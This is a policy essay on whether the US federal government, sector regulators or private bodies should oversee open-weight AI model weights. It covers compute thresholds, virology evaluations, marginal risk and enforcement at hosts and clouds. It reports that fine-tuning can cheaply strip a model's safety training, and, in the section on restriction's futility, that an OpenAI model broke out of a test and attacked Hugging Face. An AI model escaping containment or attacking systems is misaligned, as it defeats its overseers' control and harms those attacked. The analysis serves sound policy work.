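# Who should oversee foundation model weights: the US government, sector regulators or non-governmental bodies

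## Model weights and the question of who should oversee them

Model weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that determine what an AI model outputs for a given input. A large model has billions of them, stored in computer files that can be copied like any others. Whoever holds the files can run the model and change it. Overseeing weights means deciding who may have them, what a developer must test before sharing them, and what happens if a model turns out to be dangerous. In the United States, the federal government, sector regulators and private organizations all have some claim to that role. The strength of each claim depends heavily on what changes when a developer publishes weights instead of keeping them private.

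### How a model gets its weights

Training starts with random weights. The developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict the next token, and measures how wrong the prediction was. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The final weights aren't chosen by hand, and nobody can reliably predict what the model will do by inspecting them, which is why much of the oversight debate is about testing.

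A foundation model is trained on data broad enough that people can adapt the model to many different uses. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as hospital discharge notes or text in a language poorly covered by the original data. Fine-tuning takes far less money, computing power and skill than training from scratch. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that reported to the president on open weights in 2024, expected that difference to keep growing.

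### What a holder of the weights can do

Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, but never receive the weights. The developer can monitor traffic, block requests, ban accounts, quickly change the model or withdraw it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, but they keep the altered weights on their own servers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, so control over the model passes from the developer to the user. Users can run the model on private hardware where the developer cannot monitor its use, fine-tune it for any purpose, compress it to fit a smaller computer, merge it with another model, and give copies away. They can also study the model's internals, which some safety research requires.

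Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes "open-weight" models from "open source" ones, whose training data and code are also public so that others can replicate them. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

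Developers can also choose arrangements between open and closed, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and waiting for problems to surface before widening access. These arrangements depend on everyone with access keeping the files private. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks the weights were on the open internet. Much of the problem of overseeing closed and partly closed models is therefore keeping the weights secure.

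### Why publication is permanent

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back. It can delete its download page, and hosts (websites that distribute weights and cloud companies that run models for others) can remove their listings, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and share it. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution.

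A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over most of its safeguards. Closed developers train their models to decline harmful requests and add filters, monitoring and account bans around them. Publication removes these outer protections because users no longer have to reach the model through the developer. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but anyone able to change the weights can change those too.

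The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes these evaluations as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Users also talk closed models past their restrictions, but the developer can at least notice and fix the weakness. Researchers are working on safeguards that remain effective after a model's weights are published, though according to AISI no current approach guarantees safety.

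Suppose a US company wants to publish the weights of a model that hospitals would find useful, but the model also scores high on a virology test meant to show whether it could help someone cause serious harm. If the company kept the model closed, it could sell access to hospitals, watch for alarming requests and shut down the service if the model proved dangerous. A regulator could order any of these steps at any time. Once the company publishes the weights, nobody can monitor all use of the model or shut it down. An overseer therefore has to do almost everything it might do about an open model before release, using evidence from tests rather than from use.

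### What people gain from open weights

Publishing model weights does a lot of good, which makes it a difficult test case for oversight. For a hospital, the clearest benefit is privacy, because staff can run a downloaded model on patient records without the records leaving the building. Banks have the same interest in keeping their records private.

Open weights also make users less dependent on suppliers. The developer of a closed model can change or retire it even if a clinic or firm has built its work around it, whereas a downloaded copy stays as it was. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open technology, has collected some good examples. In one, farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. In another, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers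 and released the weights, data and code.

Researchers also need fixed copies of models so that others can repeat their work. Open weights let them archive the exact model they used, whereas a study that used a closed model can't be run again once that model has changed. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched about 21 million papers for signs that a language model had been used as a research instrument or studied directly. Among papers from the first half of 2026, 44.0% of those that used a single family of models used an open-weight one, and 87.2% of those that used several families included at least one open-weight family. Dunivin warns against reading this as a conversion to open science. Much of the recent growth comes from a few Chinese families, above all Alibaba's Qwen, and cost, language coverage and availability may explain it as well as principle does.

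AISI compared the cost of closed and open-weight models only on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which makes the comparison unusually clean. At list prices, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. The gap was wider in an older pair, where Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The tasks were hacking exercises, so the same savings are available to attackers.

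The effect on competition is harder to quantify. A small company that can start from a published model does not need the money to train its own. NTIA counted this lower barrier to entry as one of the main consequences of release, for both good and bad purposes. If only a few firms hold the weights of capable models, other developers have to build on those firms' terms.

### How far open models trail closed ones

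The benefits and dangers both grow with capability, so it matters how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Published estimates of the gap range from two to seven months, mostly because they measure different things.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures the lag with a general index of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He takes an open model's score and counts back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its own index and found an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

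Two other estimates cover hacking skill alone. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity version of the Epoch index, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open model in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160, against 171 for the closed leaders, and that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI ran its own trials with 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, and simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. The networks had no human defenders, so the results are a poor guide to success against a well-guarded target, but they are a fair way to rank models against one another.

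| Source | Date of figure | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General benchmarks, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, China) | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General benchmarks, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |
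| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |

There is less evidence that the gap is closing than people often suggest, and a recurring lag of a few months seems a better description. AISI did measure a narrower cyber gap in July than the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025. But *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, puts the general gap at around three months in October 2025 and four the following May. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no obvious trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo. All of these figures leave out whatever the leading labs have built but not released.

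Even with a steady lag between closed and open models, dangerous skills still reach the public after a predictable delay. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the cyber gap has "broadly held", but also that an open model now matches a closed model Anthropic released in June on three new simulated networks. The institute treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed systems get some months to fix the vulnerabilities those systems can exploit, before similar abilities appear in open models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

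Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that Chinese models took the lead in performance in late 2024 and in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, it counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. Automated systems inflate download counts, so these figures don't measure the number of users, but other measures of use also show Chinese models ahead. The American overseers under debate would therefore have no direct authority over most developers of the strongest open-weight models.

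### The question NTIA asked in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public on foundation models with widely available weights. The resulting request for comment, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), followed on February 21, 2024. One of its several dozen questions asks what part, "if any", the federal government should play in deciding how to measure risk, writing standards of good practice, and supporting or restricting the availability of weights. A follow-up asks whether other bodies, governmental or not, existing or new, should "support the government in this role" and whether this should "vary by sector".

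The question does not require a single overseer, though much of the later argument has assumed one. It centers on the government, allows with "if any" that the government might have no role, and asks who else should "support" it. The three tasks can also go to different bodies. A body that is good at measuring what a model can do may not be the right one to decide whether a company may publish it. The question also lists "supporting" the availability of weights alongside restricting it, so an overseer might fund open models as well as restrict some of them.

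NTIA also asked whether hosts should carry models that fail certain safety standards, and who should write those standards. Commenters generally agreed that releases should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond what closed models, other open models and existing tools already allow. There was much less agreement about who should assess that risk.

### Four kinds of overseer

The broadest option is government-led oversight, in which one central public body can set and enforce rules for all uses of AI. It could order the company in the test case to run the virology evaluation, read the results, and forbid the company from publishing the weights. The Commerce Department already has an office that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but testing is a much narrower power than blocking publication.

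Sector regulators are public authorities with legal powers, but each oversees one industry or activity, such as medicines, banking or electricity. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would assess a foundation model as a product for hospitals and ask whether it is safe and effective for patients. It is not obvious that the agency would also be responsible for what a member of the public might do with the weights at home.

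Non-governmental bodies have no state power of their own. This loose category includes the company that built the model, industry associations, nonprofit evaluators, standards organizations and services that host model weights. They can do a fair amount by agreement. A company can withhold its own model, an evaluator can publish an unfavorable result, and a host can decline to carry the files. But a developer that dislikes these decisions can ignore the evaluator and find another host.

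The last candidate is a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency that can overrule it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does this for American stockbrokers, under the Securities and Exchange Commission. An equivalent for AI could require the hospital company to pass a virology evaluation before publishing and penalize it for skipping the test. A federal agency could reverse the requirement or the penalty.

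## Measuring risk, setting standards and restricting release

A body needs a different strength for each of the three tasks in NTIA's question, as the hospital model with the high virology score shows.

Measuring the risk is scientific work. Specialists have to choose the virology questions, put them to the model with its refusals removed, and judge whether a correct answer would help anyone do harm. They need computing hardware and access to the weights before release, but no power over the company beyond that access, so a university or a nonprofit could do the job if the company agreed. Governments do have one advantage, because some of the knowledge needed to write and judge weapons questions is secret.

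Setting a standard means deciding what risk score is too high and what a developer whose model exceeds it must do next. These decisions depend on how much risk people will accept in return for benefits such as a useful hospital tool, so more testing can't settle them. If one company adopts a strict standard and its competitors ignore it, a competitor can still release the dangerous model. A standard-setter therefore needs broad consent from developers, hosts, customers and the people who would bear the risk.

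Restricting companies from publishing model weights requires legal force. The overseer must have authority over the company, learn of the release before it happens, and be able to impose a penalty larger than the company's gain from publishing. An agency could enforce a ban without employing any virologists if it trusted someone else's measurements of risk. Its decisions would then depend heavily on those measurements, and all the available ones have serious weaknesses.

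### Counting training operations

The easiest metric to apply is the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can work it out before training starts and a regulator can check it against a threshold without running the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and NTIA asked the public whether such a compute threshold would stay useful.

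For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The six comes from two stages of training. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as much work, which adds four more operations per weight.

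Take DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. DeepSeek reported that it has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and that training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Anyone who used the full 671 billion by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too high. The same formula gives these estimates for other open-weight models, using their developers' figures:

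| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| Evo (DNA model) | 7 billion | about 0.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.01% |

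None of these models comes near the threshold, and ranking them by training computation is a poor guide to their ability. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the computation. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency's July report to the president, gives a similar example for parameter counts. Biden's order also defined the models of concern as having at least "tens of billions of parameters". Llama 2 70B meets that definition and Llama 3 8B does not, yet Llama 3 8B does better on a number of benchmarks. Counting operations instead of parameters puts the two almost level, but still ranks Llama 2 70B higher.

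A count of the computing used in the original training also leaves out later training. In January 2025, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model far stronger at mathematics and programming. The company estimates that the extra training cost about $294,000 in computing, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3. DeepSeek also trained several small models on R1's answers, and a count for those models would exclude the computing used to train R1.

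The formula's biggest omission for the hospital model is subject matter. It gives the same result whether the training text was poetry or virology. Biden's order partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Evo, which can work with DNA, RNA and proteins, falls below even that. NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

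Industry groups also disliked the compute threshold. SIIA, a trade association of about 375 software and information companies, asked for qualitative thresholds instead in its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted measures drawn from benchmarks and evaluations, though it mistakenly described the threshold as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, when the order counted total operations. NTIA kept compute as a "first step" for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and listed other factors to weigh, including training data, evaluated capabilities and the number of people using the model.

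A compute threshold seems best used as an initial filter. It is easy to apply, and it can be crude if a better test follows, whereas a ban based on an operation count would catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Adjusting the threshold is also difficult, as NTIA pointed out. As training gets more efficient, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models, which is a reason to lower it. But as training gets cheaper, a low threshold covers too many people to be enforceable.

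### Testing what the model can do

A capability evaluation measures risk more directly. The evaluator gives the model tasks relevant to serious harm, such as planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a network, and compares its results with those of people or other models.

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, which call for knowledge that people usually gain by working in a lab. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. This result is strong evidence that a model can give expert-level advice when an experiment goes wrong.

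A model's knowledge of how to design a virus is only weak evidence that a beginner could use the model to make one. NTIA observed that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part, since someone still needs equipment and skill to produce the pathogen. Testing this directly means giving one group the model and another only the internet, then comparing what they manage to do in a laboratory with harmless substitutes. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a new model may come out before the results are ready.

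Low scores need even more caution, especially for open weights, because the evaluator may have prompted the model poorly or a user may later fine-tune it on the material it lacked. Biden's order covered models that "could be easily modified" to become dangerous, so an evaluator should test the modified version. In a 2024 comment quoted by NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security complained that none of the small studies so far had tested models trained on virology literature.

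Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as Wallace and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. This is about the most relevant evidence a developer can produce before release. But it came from the company that wanted to release the model, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

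### Comparing a release with what people already have

Even a worrying test result doesn't show that blocking a model's release would help. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a ban on this one protects very little. Marginal risk is meant to account for this. It is the expected harm if the company publishes the model minus the expected harm if it does not, and it is hard to measure because nobody ever observes both outcomes.

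NTIA turned this into three conditions. The risk must exceed that from closed models, from other technology such as search engines or smaller AI models, and from models already published. The hospital model could fail any of these conditions. Closed models may give the same help despite their safeguards, or a Chinese open-weight model may have had the same virology score for months.

SIIA recommended a procedure for assessing the risk that open models add, taken from a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. The assessor specifies the threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defenses handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the limits of the analysis. When the researchers applied this procedure in early 2024, they found considerable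 added risk from fake sexual images of real people, little from hacking, and no sign that models gave more help with biological weapons than an internet search.

Those findings soon went out of date, so whoever measures marginal risk has to keep measuring it. In AISI's 2026 tests, open-weight models broke into simulated company networks. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no current model offered more help with biological weapons than public information did. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both tightened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make such a weapon.

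A more basic problem is that the baseline changes with every release. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the chance of some disaster by no more than 5% of its current level. Ten releases that each raised it by 5% would all pass, and together they would raise it by 63%. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another, but its third condition still compares each release with earlier ones. An overseer would do well to also compare each release with a fixed baseline. Otherwise a dangerous Chinese release could make an equally dangerous American one look acceptable.

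### NTIA's answer in July 2024

NTIA received 332 comments and considered three policies. The government could restrict the weights of some models through outright bans, export controls, licenses or compulsory staged release. It could monitor the risks and build the ability to respond to them. Or it could leave open weights alone, or promote them with subsidies and government purchasing.

The agency chose monitoring and advised against restricting weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to say that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would cut off research on open models, and with it much of the evidence needed to decide whether a ban made sense. The weakness of waiting is that the evidence may arrive too late, because most studies look at models that are already public. NTIA acknowledged this problem and proposed a continuing cycle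 to deal with it:

1. Collect evidence, including from tests of closed models, whose abilities usually turn up later in open ones. The government would encourage audits and disclosure, and compel them where appropriate.
2. Evaluate the evidence against thresholds chosen in advance for each risk.
3. Act when a risk crosses its threshold and clearly outweighs the benefits, by restricting access or by some other means.

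In an appendix, NTIA works through the example of a model that helps someone make a weapon, using two indicators: how much training a person would need to succeed with the model's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. Each combination leads to a set of options, such as restricting weights or restricting the materials. Restricting weights is always an option if the model would enable an average adult, but never if it would enable only people with a specialized doctorate, presumably because they need the model least. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, but it is useful for the hospital model because the same high virology score could justify a ban or no action, depending on whom the model helps and what they can buy.

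NTIA mostly wanted the federal government to do this work, though not through a single agency. It favored central tracking of risks, with deference to agencies that already monitor a particular field. It conceded that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

The plan depended on having enough time between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and the same ability appearing in an open one, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". Among commenters in 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. The research institute MIRI (2024) estimated roughly two years, based on the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Current estimates are between two and seven months. A government that waits for a closed model to cross a threshold before consulting and writing a rule would now probably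 finish after an open model has matched it.

### Whom the commenters wanted for each task

Much of the argument among commenters was about restrictions. A surprising number supported a federal role in measurement and standards, including business groups. SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce both backed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, whose AI guidance is voluntary. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed NTIA's plan to expand the government's ability to monitor and evaluate models, and agreed that the evidence did not support restrictions.

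Neither business group wanted NIST to work alone. The Chamber asked for definitions that matched those of the G7 countries, industry groups and private standards organizations. Asked about other bodies, SIIA pointed to a list of existing efforts that included the nonprofit Partnership on AI, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and company commitments to the White House.

| Task | Central government | Regulators or courts, according to use | Companies and private bodies |
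|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring risk | SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Public Knowledge | International Center for Law & Economics | |
| Setting standards | SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | International Center for Law & Economics | Abundance Institute; Anthony Barrett, for staged release |
| Restricting weights or uses | Center for AI Policy; Johns Hopkins, if needed later; SIIA, for a narrow class of models | International Center for Law & Economics, Abundance Institute | Reason Foundation, Anthony Barrett |

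The case for regulating by use came mainly from two free-market groups. Stout (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, argued that rules should address actual harms in particular fields and ignore whether a model is open or closed. A self-driving car and a financial algorithm raise different problems, so Stout wanted light guidelines for low-risk uses, stricter review for uses such as policing, and supervised trials in which developers and regulators could learn what works. Stout also argued that broad rules written too early would mostly protect large companies that can afford to comply.

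Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, went further on behalf of the Abundance Institute. They would rely first on competition and reputation, then on existing law once somebody causes harm. They compared models to electricity, where electricians' licenses, product recalls and lawsuits deal with house fires caused by bad wiring, rather than regulation of power stations. A regulator cannot foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, but if a lender discriminates, a court can see exactly what happened.

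This works well for the lender but much less well for a pandemic, where the person responsible may be impossible to find and could never pay for the damage. The electricity comparison also fails in an important way, because a utility can disconnect a dangerous customer but a developer can't withdraw weights that someone has already downloaded. Stout's example of Google's Gemini model has the same problem. Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures until Google switched the feature off, which Google could do because the model was closed. Stout calls biological and nuclear weapons "obvious subjects for regulatory control", and the disagreement there is more about how broadly to define the dangerous models.

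SIIA took a middle position, wanting the government to concentrate on harmful uses and to oversee models directly only if they met a narrow definition of dual use. The definition would exclude a large model if its safeguards made it extremely difficult to modify for dangerous purposes. This exemption is workable for closed models, but few open-weight models would qualify because users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

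Others opposed any restrictions on weights. Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* would leave the choice to developers, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024) expected restrictions to fail much as earlier attempts to control encryption had. Some commenters, including the Abundance Institute, also raised First Amendment concerns.

Supporters of stronger controls disagreed about when to use them. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked for better forecasting and for measures to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Johns Hopkins did not want immediate export controls on models, but thought the biological risks serious enough that the government should prepare controls in advance. Anthony Barrett proposed that developers offer limited access first and publish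 weights only after enough time had passed without serious harm. All three proposals appear in NTIA's endnotes or elsewhere in the public record, and the Johns Hopkins position is the closest to what the agency finally recommended.

### What happened to the recommendations

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report came out. This ended the requirement to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. NTIA's recommendations were only advice to the president, so the new administration had no duty to follow them.

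The decision not to restrict weights held up better than the plan for revisiting it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that White House support for American open-weight models was growing by July 2025, but that there was no enforceable federal framework specific to them. NIST's guidance remained voluntary. The industry had no common standard for deciding when a model was safe to publish, so one company could release a model that another would have considered too dangerous. The federal testing office that NTIA had counted on did continue, under the new name CAISI.

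### What each task would need to know about the hospital model

To measure the risk, an evaluator would need the model's virology score with its refusals removed, and again after fine-tuning on virology papers. It would also need the scores of the best closed and open models, including Chinese ones, on the same questions. It would want some evidence on whether someone without a doctorate does better in the laboratory with the model than with a search engine, and on how hard the necessary materials are to buy. The number of training operations would help only in deciding whether to evaluate the model at all.

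A standard-setter would need to know what hospitals gain from having the weights that they couldn't get from a closed service. Privacy is a strong reason for hospitals to have the weights, but perhaps a version with weaker virology knowledge would serve them just as well. Other developers would have to state what limit they would accept for their own models, and biosecurity specialists and hospital staff should also help decide the limit.

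Before restricting the release, an agency would need a law that covers this company and this kind of publication. It would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, such as giving the weights only to hospitals that agree to keep them secure. It would also need to find out quickly whether anyone outside the company already has a copy.

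## Where a restriction on published weights can be enforced

An order not to publish a model is easiest to enforce while the developer holds the only copy. After publication, copies reach websites, cloud companies, businesses and private computers, and an overseer's remaining options differ in each place.

### From the developer to a private computer

Before publication, a government with authority over the company can forbid the release, and the company's own management or an SRO can delay it. The order covers one set of files in known hands, so an inspector can check whether the company has obeyed. But a company determined to publish could train and release the model in another country, and a thief or careless research partner could put the files online, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA model. In *Responsibility follows control*, on the blog dri.es, the software developer Dries Buytaert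 argues for blocking a release only if product safeguards and rules on use "could not prevent a serious danger in time". He nevertheless considers the permanence of publication the best argument for acting before release.

Once the weights are public, the next place to enforce a restriction is the website that distributes them. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company that carried more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). It can delete a listing and block new uploads of the same file. To recognize an exact copy, the site computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and compares it with a list of banned hashes. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy passes the check. To catch altered copies, the site has to compare the weights themselves, which is a lot of work. Alibaba's Qwen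 family alone has over 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026). If a listing is deleted, people can still try a foreign site or BitTorrent.

Cloud companies matter to enforcement because the most capable models are too big for most private computers, and people without the hardware to run them have to rent it. Even compressed to four bits (half a byte) per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 336 gigabytes, roughly ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. At the same precision, Llama 3 8B needs only 4 gigabytes.

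If customers pick the model from a cloud company's catalog, the company knows which model they are using and can check their identity or cut them off. The International Center for Law & Economics would concentrate on this point of access, along with identity systems and monitoring tools. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the center's blog, Truth on the Market, opposes export controls on models and also argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act. But a customer who rents a bare machine and uploads the model files looks much like any other customer, and cloud companies don't normally read what customers store. Customers can also get around a restriction by using foreign clouds. Gomes cites a count of 30 countries with public cloud sites that offer the necessary chips.

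A business that runs the model itself has more reason than an individual to obey a ban, because it has auditors, insurers, contracts and assets that a court can seize. A health regulator can ask a hospital which models it runs. Many businesses won't run the model themselves. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that firms hosting a model for others may offer contractual protections and established security controls. Regulators can easily find those firms. A ban is harder to enforce against employees who use the model on their own devices.

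Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on a private computer without sending anything to anyone, so no overseer, public or private, can see this use. Police can search a suspect's computer, but usually only after other evidence has led them there. US officials acknowledge that they can't realistically remove or block models that people have already downloaded and run themselves, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*.

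### The argument that restriction is futile

Opponents of a ban on published weights usually reason as follows:

1. Published weights spread too quickly for anyone to recall them.
2. Anyone with a copy can run it where no overseer can see or stop them.
3. People who want to do serious harm will take the trouble to get a copy.
4. Law-abiding companies and researchers will obey the ban and lose a useful tool.
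5. The ban therefore has real costs and prevents little or no harm.

The AI reporter Tony Peng says that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" and that bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway.

The first premise is true of any popular model, but only after publication, so it is an argument against stopping a first release only if an equally dangerous model is already public. The second is true of small models but only partly true of large ones, which need expensive or rented hardware. At least one incident supports the fourth. According to Rosenquist, in *To Ban or Not Ban Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, an OpenAI model broke out of a test in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, whose security team had to use a Chinese open-weight model to deal with it. A strict ban would have denied Hugging Face that tool.

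The argument relies most on its third premise, which has the least evidence behind it. In an invented example, 1,000 people would try to cause a catastrophe with an easily available model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a ban deters 950 of them and the other 50 are no more skilled than the rest, the chance falls to about 5%. But if those 50 are the only ones who could have succeeded, the ban achieves nothing. So the argument depends on whether the people willing to hunt for a banned model are also the people able to use it. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, since finding the model and using it both take technical skill, but finding a file is much easier than growing a virus.

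### A ban enforced at hosts

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the fullest reply in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He wants the government to review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. He argues that the bad actors Peng describes would still need somewhere to get the weights or run them, usually Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He expects banned models to remain available in the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, but ordinary companies and users would rarely go there. He adds that governments outlaw guns, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws.

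Restricting published weights is more like enforcing copyright than controlling guns, because copying a file is nearly free, whereas someone has to manufacture and transport each gun. Decades of copyright enforcement haven't ended piracy, but they have kept pirated software out of shops and off most company computers. A ban enforced at hosting sites could probably do about as well. It would help substantially against fake sexual images, where many casual users each do some of the harm. It would help less with the hospital model's virology knowledge, since one capable person with a copy might be enough to cause serious harm.

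MacCarthy also rejects the claim that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Users can remove them from closed models too. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. OpenAI can at least close that service. Even so, removable safeguards are a reason to test an open model with them off.

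Export controls are a more limited tool. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work on open models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Khawam opens with the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive, which required a license before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's closed models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The directive took effect almost immediately because every user depended on Anthropic's servers.

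Nothing similar exists for an open model. To comply with a license requirement, the developer would have to identify everyone who downloads the weights. Another Just Security article says this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about misuse at home. An export control on open weights is in effect a ban on publishing them, so it has to come before release. After release, it might still apply to American cloud companies with foreign customers, but that is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as an open legal question whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

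### Whether restrictions push users somewhere worse

Another objection is that a restriction could make things worse even if it cuts off access to a model. Gomes argues that people who lose access and have no supervised alternative move to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where fewer people can check what they do.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls in about eight months. Neither case involves model weights. The survey doesn't show how many employees obey the bans, and the smuggling case doesn't show how many chips the controls kept out.

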